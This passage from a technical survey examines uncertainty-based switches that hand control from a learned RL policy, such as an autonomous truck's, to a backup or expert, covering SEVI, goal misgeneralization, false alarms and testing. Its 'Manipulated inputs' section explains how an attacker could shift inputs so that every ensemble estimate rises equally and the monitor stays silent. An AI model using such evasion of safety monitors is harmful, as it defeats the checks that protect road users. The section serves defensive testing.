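$$y_{\text{alone}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad y_{\text{switched}} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{run}})$$

Here $a_{\text{run}}$ is the action the whole system would take in $s'$. If the learned policy would choose "go", with an estimated value of 6.5, but the switch would choose "stop", with a value of 3.6, the two targets are 6.2 and 3.4, respectively.

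With the first target, the Q-values describe a policy that never runs without the backup. The agent never takes "go" in that state, so it gets no data to correct the estimate of 6.5. With the second, the Q-values describe the system as it runs, but they depend on the threshold and the backup. The agent may learn to approach intersections fast because the backup always brakes in time, which becomes dangerous if the operator later raises the threshold or removes the switch.

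Frequent fallback also gives the agent less experience of the learned policy's own choices. If fast cars appear in 30,000 training steps and the backup takes over in 95% of them, the learned policy acts in only 1,500. The agent still sees the results of braking, but it learns little about whether "go" would have worked, so the networks may keep disagreeing and triggering the switch.

### SEVI: a switch during training on a real robot

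Shithil and Liu (*SEVI*, October 2026) tested a switch on a robot arm while the arm was learning. In one simulated task, the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. In the other, it had to carry a square nut to a peg. In the third task, a real arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board.

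SEVI uses a safety critic, a network that estimates danger rather than reward. The critic's first output is risk, the discounted probability of a future safety violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, c_k\right]$$

The signal $c_k$ is 1 if a violation occurs $k$ steps later and 0 otherwise, and the sum ends at the first violation. Because of the discount, the risk threshold also affects when the agent switches. If the discount factor were 0.95, a violation certain to occur eight steps later would have a risk of 0.66. A threshold of 0.65 would trigger the switch eight steps before the violation, or 0.8 seconds for the USB robot.

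The critic also estimates epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble. It outputs three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe how much evidence supports its risk estimate, and calculates:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 3, the uncertainty is 0.5 when the evidence is weak ($\nu = 1$) and 0.05 when it is stronger ($\nu = 10$). SEVI runs two such critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainties. If either value reaches its threshold, an action from a recovery policy replaces the proposed action.

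Shithil and Liu set the thresholds once, before the robot began to learn online, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The thresholds for risk and uncertainty were 0.44 and 0.56 for the blocks, 0.61 and 0.64 for the nut, and 0.65 and 0.45 for the USB connector. Changing both thresholds by 20% altered success rates by less than 8% for the blocks, 9% for the nut and 5% for the USB connector.

They also trained the recovery policy in advance, because practising recovery near a failure can damage the robot. A person steered the arm from near-failure states back to safety, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times for the real one. The policy learned to stay close to these demonstrations while reducing the predicted risk. During online training, the system stored the actions the robot executed, including the recovery policy's, and used them to improve the main policy.

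The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run and the final success rate. Each simulated result comes from five runs and each USB result from three sessions of three hours.

| Training method | Blocks: unsafe / success | Nut: unsafe / success | USB: unsafe / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety switch (SERL) | 270 / 67% | 450 / 52% | 56 / 71% |
| Penalty for violations (SAC-C) | 281 / 71% | 410 / 55% | 37 / 70% |
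| Switch on risk, standard critic (SQRL) | 220 / 75% | 358 / 61% | 35 / 68% |
| Switch on risk, SEVI's critic | 234 / 77% | 360 / 63% | 32 / 66% |
| Switch on risk or uncertainty (SEVI) | 154 / 81% | 310 / 67% | 15 / 83% |

SEVI's critic did not clearly improve results when the switch used risk alone. Adding the uncertainty threshold reduced unsafe events by 34% on the blocks, 14% on the nut and 53% on the USB task, so most of the benefit probably came from detecting unreliable risk estimates. Across the tasks, using both risk and uncertainty led to 31% fewer unsafe events than using uncertainty alone. The improvement on the USB task held for two different kinds of recovery behaviour.

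The robot kept learning with the protection on. In a representative USB session, SEVI reached 84% success after 175 minutes, compared with 69% for the standard critic, and needed the recovery policy less often as training went on. But there were still 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu do not claim to guarantee that violations won't happen.

SEVI returns control as soon as the proposed action meets both thresholds, with no hysteresis or minimum holding time. Shithil and Liu report that early in training it can switch back and forth near failures, and they list better switching as future work.

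They also compared the critic with an ensemble as a predictor of unsafe runs. On unfamiliar versions of the three tasks, SEVI's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on unsafe and safe runs) was 80%, 65% and 74%, compared with 74%, 59% and 64% for the ensemble. On the real robot, SEVI took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the ensemble took 8.2, a difference that matters little when decisions are 100 milliseconds apart. No training run used the ensemble to control the switch, so the unsafe-event counts do not show how well it would have done so.

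### Time-limited advice from an expert

A fixed threshold is difficult to use while an ensemble is still learning, because the scale of its disagreement changes. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) used a moving threshold instead. A simulated car learned to cross intersections without traffic lights, and it followed an expert's advice when its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty exceeded a set percentile of recent values. The expert was a rule-based driving program with access to the position of every vehicle.

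This threshold adapts to the agent's progress, but it is relative only to recent uncertainty readings. With a 90th-percentile threshold and steady readings, about a tenth of the readings will exceed it however competent the agent has become. If everything becomes unfamiliar at once, the threshold soon rises with the readings. A relative threshold may be acceptable for choosing when to give advice in simulation, but a switch that protects a real vehicle needs a fixed reference.

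After each request, the agent followed the expert for a commitment period, because a single step of advice would show it only part of a manoeuvre. It then had to act alone for a cooldown period. A budget also limited the share of training during which advice was available. The expert's actions went into the same replay buffer as the agent's own and earned rewards by the same rules, so the agent could learn to do better than the expert.

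The table shows success rates without the expert's help at intersections not used in training. Traffic density is relative to the maximum the simulation allowed.

| Commitment and cooldown (steps) | Advice budget | Success at density 0.75 | Success at density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
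| 5 and 5 | 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| 10 and 20 | 50% | 65.9% | 53.4% |
| 5 and 5, with early stopping | 75% | 72.1% | 59.3% |

Single steps of advice brought no clear benefit, and a budget of 75% left the agent worse off than no advice, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to excessive reliance on the expert. The difference between the 50% and 75% budgets is large enough to be fairly convincing, but the ranking of nearby settings is uncertain because each had only three training runs, with standard deviations of about 3 to 9 percentage points.

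Early stopping ended the advice once the ensemble estimated that the agent's own action was likely to beat the expert's. The required probability started at $\lambda$ and was multiplied by $\rho$ at each step. If both were 0.9, it would fall from 90% to 53% after five steps. Early stopping recovered most of the lost performance at a budget of 75% but made results slightly worse at 50%.

A cooldown is safe in simulation but could be dangerous on a road, because it blocks the expert even if a new hazard appears. A real vehicle should limit how much the agent learns from the expert but still let the expert step in. Abouelazm and colleagues tested this kind of protection after training, with a car that braked to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. The success rate at density 0.75 rose from 73.5% to 76%.

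### Safety critics that become too cautious

A safety critic can hold back learning by making too many actions look dangerous. During training, an agent often maximises its estimated reward minus a multiple $\lambda$ of its estimated cost:

$$Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(s,a)$$

Suppose three actions have true costs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but the critic estimates 0.9 for all of them. It then subtracts the same amount from each, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safest one. A switch with a cost limit of 0.5 would reject all three actions, and one with a limit above 0.9 would accept all three. No limit can separate the safest action from the others, because their estimates are the same.

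Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, studied this problem in conservative safety critics, which deliberately overestimate costs. Their alternative concentrates the overestimation on actions that are uncertain or appear costly. It also estimates the costs of the most uncertain actions from similar, less uncertain ones, giving closer actions more weight. If two similar actions at distances 1 and 3 have costs of 0.2 and 1.0, the estimate is 0.4. This averaging could hide a small hazard between safe examples, so the method limits how far each update can move the critic.

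In a simulated driving task with 20 hazards, Bethell and colleagues measured each critic's error in capturing how the true cost changed from place to place. The error was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for a standard one and 0.10 for theirs. They then tested trained agents ten times on a harder task with a cost limit of 5, in which the agent had to press the right button among 14 hazards and three wrong buttons.

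| Agent | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 100% | 31.3 |
| Standard safety critic | 0% | 0.0 |
| Conservative safety critic | 80% | 14.1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted safety critic | 100% | 13.6 |

The agent with the standard critic avoided every hazard but never completed the task. A low accident count can mean the agent has learned to do almost nothing, so a test of a switch must also measure task success. The uncertainty-weighted critic restored success, but the agent's average cost was still nearly three times the limit and varied widely between runs.

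## Why the trigger stays silent or fires needlessly

Even with a well-set threshold and careful timing, the switch works only if disagreement is high where the backup policy would do better and low elsewhere. If the networks agree as closely in a dangerous state as they do on an empty road, lowering the threshold cannot fix the missed detection. The designer therefore has to find out why the signal was wrong before changing anything.

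### Errors that all the networks share

Disagreement reveals only the part of an error that differs between networks. Let $Q$ be the true value of an action, $b$ the average error of all the networks, and $e_k$ the amount by which network $k$ deviates from that average. Then:

$$Q_k = Q + b + e_k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Var}_k[Q_k] = \mathrm{Var}_k[e_k]$$

The shared error $b$ cancels out of the variance. Suppose that in training, "go" was worth slightly more when the crossing cars were fast, because they cleared the intersection sooner. Networks with the same structure and similar training data may all extend that trend to a car at 25 metres per second. Their estimates for "go" are 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.2 and 7.8, although it ends in a collision worth −8.1. The shared error is 16.1, but the variance is only 0.02. Adding networks would make the variance estimate more precise but would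 not reduce the shared error.

Networks that share layers have even more in common. *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) used ten outputs on top of the same two hidden layers. If those layers discard a detail of the input, none of the ten outputs can respond to it.

To look for shared errors, the designer can leave a known hazard out of training, such as cars faster than 12 metres per second, and then test the ensemble on it. Running the learned policy many times from each test state gives the true values. The switch would miss states where the error is large but the disagreement is small. If such states are common, it may help to train some members in a different simulator or on differently processed inputs. Separate random samples from one simulator still contain all of that simulator's mistakes.

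### Hazards that the inputs do not show

Disagreement is calculated from the current input, so two situations with the same input always produce the same disagreement. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, distinguish a change in what the agent observes from a change in how the world responds to its actions:

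$$P_{\text{train}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \ne P_{\text{test}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Ice is a change of the second kind. The truck's inputs are positions, speeds and headings, which are the same on an icy road until somebody brakes. No threshold, prior or number of networks can make the ensemble react before then.

This failure is easy to expose in a simulator by halving the road's grip, keeping the starting inputs the same, and checking whether collisions rise while the alarm rate stays the same. Fixing it requires new information, either from a road-grip sensor or from comparing the predicted next state with the actual one. If the truck brakes for a second and slows by 1.5 metres per second instead of the predicted 3, something is wrong. In the earlier icy-road example, the truck is 40 metres from the line, so it would find this out too late to stop. If it tested its brakes for one second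 at 100 metres, it would end the test about 86 metres from the line and need another 61 metres to stop.

### Manipulated inputs

An attacker can also make a dangerous state look safe. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Gal in which manipulated images raised an image classifier's epistemic uncertainty. This suggests that uncertainty can expose some attacks, but an attacker who knows about the ensemble can try to keep its disagreement low.

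For a small change $\delta$ to the input, network $k$'s estimate for "go" changes by about $g_k \cdot \delta$, where $g_k$ lists how strongly the estimate responds to each input. The attacker looks for a change that raises every estimate by the same amount $c$:

$$g_k \cdot \delta = c \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

Ten networks give ten equations. The truck's input includes several numbers for each vehicle, so a few vehicles usually provide enough variables to solve the equations. If the networks rate "go" at about −2 and "stop" at 3.6, a change with $c = 6$ raises "go" to about 4 and leaves the variance unchanged, so the truck pulls out without an alarm. The required change may be large enough to notice, and the straight-line approximation gets worse as the change grows, so this argument shows only that low disagreement does not rule out an attack.

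A test should include two attacks of the same size, one that only raises the estimated value of the wrong action and one that also keeps the ensemble's disagreement low. An ensemble that detects the first may miss the second. Checks against physical limits are harder to evade. For example, a car that was 60 metres away and approaching cannot be 100 metres away a second later. A second sensor also helps if the attacker cannot alter both.

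### Networks that learned the same wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Moving right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn.

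They name two conditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a substitute goal must match the intended one in training but differ from it later. Both conditions are common, so the outcome depends largely on which goal is easier to learn with the given network and training method. In a maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

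Success rates can hide the problem by making failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

The wrong behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds. This is the most worrying result for an ensemble, because different starting weights are one of its main sources of variety. If several value networks have all learned that running right leads to 10 points, their estimates are unlikely to disagree as the agent jumps over the coin.

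### Asking for help after the mistake

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's own uncertainty would reveal the problem in time. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the end and an expert on levels with the coin anywhere. The agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose the action whenever a trigger fired.

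Trinh and colleagues tested five triggers based on the agent's action preferences, such as one that fired when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. They set the thresholds at percentiles from the training levels. The agent scored higher with each of the five triggers than it did without help, and no trigger was significantly better than the others.

The triggers mostly fired at the far right wall, after the agent had already missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. A threshold that would fire in 20% of steps in training also fired in about 20% of steps on the altered levels, so the agent was hardly more uncertain overall than in training. Late help could still raise the score because missing a coin need not end the game, but help would come too late for a truck that had already pulled out in front of a car.

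Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar inputs close to one point and treats inputs that land far from it as unusual. It barely beat the uncertainty triggers when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better on the agent's internal features, but its alarms had no apparent connection to the coin.

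Asking for help at random times beat all five uncertainty triggers and did about as well as the novelty detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so if the agent asks in 10% of steps and needs 50 steps to reach the coin, it gets about five expert actions on the way, whereas a trigger that fires at the wall gives it none.

Trinh and colleagues trained two more triggers directly on the altered levels with the expert's help, which a designer normally can't do. The results showed how much better the timing could be. The trigger given the raw image fired in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features fired in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where many coins happened to lie. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all.

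The experiment did not include an ensemble of value networks, so it is indirect evidence about the truck's switch. Value networks might keep information that this agent discarded, although Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their CoinRun agent that estimates value had also learned a substitute goal based on location.

### Exposing and preventing a shared wrong goal

In the basic test, the designer separates things that always went together in training and records when the first alarm comes. If every dangerous car in the truck's training came from the left, for example, the designer can send some from the right. An alarm is timely only if the backup policy could still have prevented the harm.

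The same idea works as prevention. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued the right goal far more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rarer exceptions may not be enough. If the coin is elsewhere in 1 level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right and misses those coins still averages 9.99 points out of 10, so training that maximises the average score barely corrects it. The alternative is to minimise the agent's largest regret in any level, where regret is the gap between its score and the best possible score. For this agent, regret is the full 10 points in a level with a displaced coin. The paper proves that approximately solving this problem is robust to goal misgeneralization, while approximately maximising the average is not if such levels are rare enough. The designer must still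 be able to generate levels where running right misses the coin.

Some policies can be read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree policy on a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general goal, and tests with a moved goal could then check this. Neural networks can't be read this way, so evaluating them depends more on testing. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from over 100 training procedures in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each, and tries to predict an agent's behaviour there from how it was trained.

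Agents can also learn when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded language-model agents for useful questions. Training raised the share of their questions that were needed and the share of needed questions that they asked. Agents trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa. The CoinRun agent never had such a reward, but the HiL-Bench tasks are very different from vehicle control.

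### What theory guarantees about asking in time

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that must avoid irreparable harm while it learns from a mentor. The agent tries to maximise the product of $\mu_t$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, over all steps. A 99.9% chance at each step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

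Their first result is that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and lets the safe action in each be independent of the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there.

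The positive result limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be and assumes that advice carries over between similar situations:

$$\left|\,\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\,\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, and $L$ limits how quickly old advice loses its value as the new input gets further from the old one. If $L$ is 0.01 per metre per second, using advice about a car that was 2 metres per second slower adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

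The algorithm queries the mentor at random with a fixed probability, to learn which policy the mentor follows. It also queries the mentor whenever it is about to take an action for which it has no mentor example close enough to the current input. Over long periods, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps with a query go to zero.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With the recommended settings and a million steps, the formula for random questions gives a probability of 10% for one input and 72% for ten. The truck has more than ten inputs, so the theorem does not offer a practical rule for it. The theorem does support measuring distance from situations in which the chosen action was known to be right, which catches errors that confident networks share. The distance still has to be based on the relevant features. For example, two CoinRun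 levels that differ only in the coin's position look identical if the features leave out the coin.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) later extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in environments with infinitely many states, where some actions cannot be undone and nobody resets the agent. The agent eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

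*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains for a guaranteed reward of 0, much like a switch with a backup that is always safe. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited and can grow with distance from familiar inputs. If the reward is 1 − 0.1 times the distance, an input at distance 10,000 gives −999, which cancels the reward from 999 perfect steps. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that tries the policy without regard to distance can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is far from familiar ones, no agent can safely find out whether the policy works there, because it learns nothing about the policy by abstaining. Their algorithm therefore explores only within a trusted region and stops wherever the evidence shows harm.

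### Alarms without danger

**Equally good actions** cause false alarms when the switch compares the actions that ensemble members propose. Eilers and colleagues trained an ensemble of agents to reach a goal on a 10 by 10 grid, moving up, down, left or right around obstacles. On the diagonals leading to the goal, a vertical and a horizontal step are equally good, so the agents split between them and the ensemble appeared uncertain although nothing was wrong.

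Eilers and colleagues counted the votes for each action and took the variance of the counts, which is high when the agents agree. With ten agents and four actions, a unanimous vote (10, 0, 0, 0) has a variance of 18.75, an even split between two actions has 6.25, and a near-random vote (3, 3, 2, 2) has 0.25. To remove the harmless splits, they replaced the unknown obstacle with a familiar one, recalculated the variance and subtracted the original. On a diagonal far from the obstacle, both values are 6.25, so the difference is zero. Next to the unknown obstacle, the difference might be 6.25 − 0.25 = 6, which counts as an alarm.

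| Trigger | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | – |
| Vote variance | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Vote variance minus familiar case | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The correction reduced misses by more than a third at about the same false-alarm rate. However, it requires knowing which object is unfamiliar and what to replace it with, and a system with that information would have little need for the ensemble. Comparing Q-values instead of actions, as Rotman and colleagues did in their streaming experiment, is a simpler remedy.

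**Rare but harmless states** cause alarms because the networks have too little data on them to agree. The car leaving the intersection at 23 metres per second is one example. To find others, the designer can run both policies in the simulator from every state that set off an alarm. States where the learned policy does at least as well as the backup belong in the next round of training, which should bring the networks into agreement.

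**Disagreement that leaves the best action unchanged** arises when the networks differ about something that affects every action alike. They may disagree about how long a traffic jam beyond the intersection will last, and so about the value of both "go" and "stop". The variance of the difference between the learned action $a_L$ and the backup's action $a_B$ removes what the two have in common:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Q(a_L) - Q(a_B)] = \mathrm{Var}[Q(a_L)] + \mathrm{Var}[Q(a_B)] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[Q(a_L), Q(a_B)]$$

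If both variances are 17.6 and the networks' estimates for the two actions rise and fall together exactly, the covariance is also 17.6 and the result is zero. Such a trigger does not fire in the traffic jam but, like the vote of Zhou and colleagues, it can also fail to fire when the networks disagree about how good the situation is. It is safest when used to sort recorded alarms or when combined with a higher limit on the plain variance.

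**Undertrained members** raise disagreement everywhere. Suppose four networks estimate the value of "go" at 8.1, 7.9, 8.0 and 8.2, and a fifth, which has learned more slowly, estimates 3.0. The variance is 4.1, well above a threshold of 1, but without the fifth network it is 0.01. The designer can recalculate the variance on familiar states, leaving out one member at a time. If one member causes most of the alarms, it needs more training or a replacement. Discarding the outlier while the truck is driving is riskier, because in an unfamiliar state it may be the only network whose estimate reflects the danger.

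### How well ensembles detect unfamiliar states

Sedlmeier and colleagues ran one of the early tests with Q-values. Their agents learned to find a path between two rooms on a grid or to land a spacecraft on a pad. After training, they moved the start, goal or landing pad progressively further from the usual positions. The trigger fired when the variance of the ten outputs exceeded its average on familiar data by more than one standard deviation.

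Detection improved as the changes grew, and with random priors added, it reached an F1 score of 0.903 on the most altered landing task. Priors also helped separate familiar from unfamiliar states. The gap in disagreement between the two kept widening during training. Dropout showed no such gap and did not detect the changes reliably.

A detector with an F1 score of 0.9 can still raise many false alarms. If half the test states are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of them and fires on 16% of familiar ones scores 0.90. (If disagreement is normally distributed, 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean.) If only 1 state in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the same detector scores 0.01, because more than 99% of its alarms are false.

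Recent results vary with the task. Zhang's ensembles recognised unfamiliar power-grid episodes almost perfectly. The ensemble that Shithil and Liu compared with SEVI's critic was much less accurate, but it had to predict which robot runs would become unsafe, which is harder than recognising a changed environment and closer to what switching to a backup policy requires.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of rules for handing over control. It covers 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot tasks. In each of these 19 environments, an agent trained on easier or different tasks could hand control to an expert at any step and take it back later. Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 handover rules from 23 methods.

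Each step under the expert incurred a penalty equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps and $\alpha$ is 0.5, each step of help deducts 0.1 points, so leaving every step to the expert earns 5 points after penalties. Danesh and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and combined the results into one score, so a rule could not win by doing well at only one value of $\alpha$.

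No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with the best probability chosen in advance, was again among the strongest. Simple confidence measures based on the agent's action preferences clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Trinh and colleagues had found Deep SVDD better in CoinRun. Results from one environment therefore don't reliably predict results in another, and a designer should include random switching at the same fallback rate in every comparison to test whether the trigger's timing helps.

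Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the weak results. They used a learning algorithm to train a handover rule directly, with access to the expert and the test environments. This brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas choosing better among the existing rules helped little. Rules with a single threshold on a single signal were apparently too simple. In 15 environments, the directly trained rules did better when they used the raw observation as well as the agent's internal signals, which is consistent with the missing-coin example.

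To choose thresholds without access to the expert, they trained a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks and used the fully trained agent as the expert. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 environments, ahead of fixed rules such as always asking. That figure probably overstates how well the tuning works, because they left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak agent. None of the 23 methods used an ensemble of value networks, so the benchmark does not show how the truck's trigger would rank.

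### When a second trigger is worth its false alarms

Since each signal misses different things, a designer can add a novelty detector or a separate risk estimate and switch when any of them fires, but each added trigger also brings false alarms. If those are independent, two triggers that each fire on 2% of safe steps have a combined rate of 3.96%, and five have a rate of 9.6%. Whether a new trigger is worth adding depends on how many dangerous states it catches that the old one misses. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million steps were dangerous, and the ensemble missed 50 of them. A second trigger that catches 25 of those 50 adds about 19,600 false alarms, or about 780 per extra catch. That is better than lowering the ensemble's own threshold, which added about 1,500 per extra catch. If the second trigger catches only 5 of the 50, it adds about 3,900 false alarms per extra catch, and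 lowering the threshold is better.

Requiring both triggers to fire would reduce false alarms to 0.04%, but the agent would then not switch to the backup policy if either trigger failed to fire. This makes sense only when one trigger is known to fire in harmless situations and the other can filter out those alarms.

The case for using a risk estimate is fairly strong. Hoel and colleagues avoided collisions with much less delay by combining two kinds of uncertainty, and SEVI had fewer unsafe events with a risk threshold than with uncertainty alone. A risk estimate responds to familiar dangers even when all the networks agree. But it is trained on the same experience as the ensemble, so it may make the same errors about unfamiliar dangers.

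Less evidence supports adding a novelty detector. It can flag a strange input even when all the value networks agree, but such detectors ranked harm poorly in Zhang's tests and did no better than random requests on CoinRun. A novelty detector is worth adding if tests with left-out hazards show that it catches dangerous states the other triggers miss. Neither addition helps with black ice that no sensor registers.

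To limit the total false-alarm rate, the designer can convert each signal to its percentile among familiar states, use the highest percentile as a combined score, and set one threshold on that score. For example, if disagreement is at the 97th percentile and novelty at the 99.6th, the combined score is 99.6. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of combined scores from new episodes under familiar conditions limits all triggers together to about 1% of familiar steps, whether or not their errors are independent. The missed-detection rate also needs to be measured with the combined score, using critical states.

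### From symptom to remedy

The simulator can usually distinguish between these causes, because it allows the designer to repeat a state and change one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks agree on a value that is badly wrong | Shared errors | Leave a known hazard out of training; compare error with disagreement | Members with different inputs or simulators |
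| Outcomes get worse while inputs and alarms stay the same | Hazard missing from the inputs | Change road grip or braking, keep the inputs | New sensor; compare predicted and actual motion |
| A small input change reverses the decision without an alarm | Manipulated inputs | Attack the values and the disagreement together | Physical limits on inputs; independent second sensor |
| Skilful behaviour towards the wrong end, with a late alarm or none | Same wrong goal in all members | Separate features that coincided in training; time the first alarm | More varied training |
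| Proposed actions differ but lead to equal results | Equally good actions | Run each proposed action from the same state | Compare Q-values instead of actions |
| Alarms in unusual states that the learned policy handles well | Rare but harmless states | Run both policies from each flagged state | Add these states to training |
| High variance, but every network ranks the actions alike | Uncertainty common to all actions | Compute the variance of the difference | Use the difference, with a higher limit on plain variance |
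| Frequent alarms in ordinary traffic | Undertrained member | Leave out each member in turn | Train it longer or replace it, then recalibrate |

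## Testing the switch before and after deployment

To find out how the switch will perform on new episodes, the designer has to fix the networks, threshold, timing rule and backup policy, then test on episodes that influenced none of those choices. Adjusting the threshold until the simulated collisions stop shows only that some setting works on the episodes used for tuning.

### The order of the tests

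1. Freeze the whole system and record its version.
2. Run it in new episodes under familiar conditions and measure how often it switches.
3. Run it under kinds of change that played no part in training or calibration, each at several strengths.
4. Repeat the same episodes with other switching rules.
5. Run both policies from every state in which the switch fired.
6. Work out which failure rates the number of episodes can rule out.
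7. If the results lead to any change in the system, freeze the new version and start again with fresh episodes.

Step 2 is necessary because the false-alarm rate in use can differ from the designer's target. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested failure monitors on simulated robot arms that follow written instructions in *RESCUE*. They set each threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful episodes. On new episodes, a monitor that counted the steps since the arm last moved by more than a centimetre gave false alarms in 7.25%, and one that read the robot's internal features gave them in 26.5%.

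For step 3, a threshold calibrated on fast cars needs testing on a different kind of fault, such as reversing cars or delayed sensor readings. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such held-out faults because designers can tune a detector to any published set. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated spacecraft landing and found large differences between faults. Random sensor noise was almost trivial to detect, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.999 for the best detector. When the fault changed the craft's motion only while the main engine fired, the best detector reached 0.636, where 0.5 is chance. Results also depended on the fault's strength. For a fault that exaggerated all movements, one detector's area rose from 0.608 at the mildest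 setting to 0.927 at the strongest, so a test with only strong faults would have made it look much better than it is.

### What to compare the switch with

Suppose a tester runs five switching rules on the same 1,000 intersection episodes, with these results:

| Rule | Time under the backup | Collisions | Crossed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0% | 40 | 960 | 0 |
| Always use the backup | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
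| Switch at random | 5% | 37 | 958 | 5 |
| Switch on disagreement | 5% | 12 | 950 | 38 |
| Switch with perfect hindsight | 1% | 0 | 996 | 4 |

Comparing the agent with one that **never switches** shows whether the switch prevents more harm than it causes. In this example, the switch prevents a net 28 collisions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations that run the same scenarios with and without a monitor. Such a comparison might show that the switch prevented 30 collisions and caused 2 new ones, and those 2 episodes are worth examining closely.

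**Always using the backup** shows whether the learned policy improves on the backup. The truck's backup never crosses, so it is a weak baseline. In the video-streaming tests, the backup usually beat the learned policy on mismatched data, so a switch that did worse than the backup alone would have been pointless there.

**Switching at random** at the same fallback rate shows how much of the benefit comes from simply running the backup more often. In the table, that explains 3 of the 28 avoided collisions. The random takeovers should last as long as the real ones, since ten separate seconds of braking have a different effect from ten in a row. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018) made a similar comparison between a learned rule for requesting help and random requests on the same budget.

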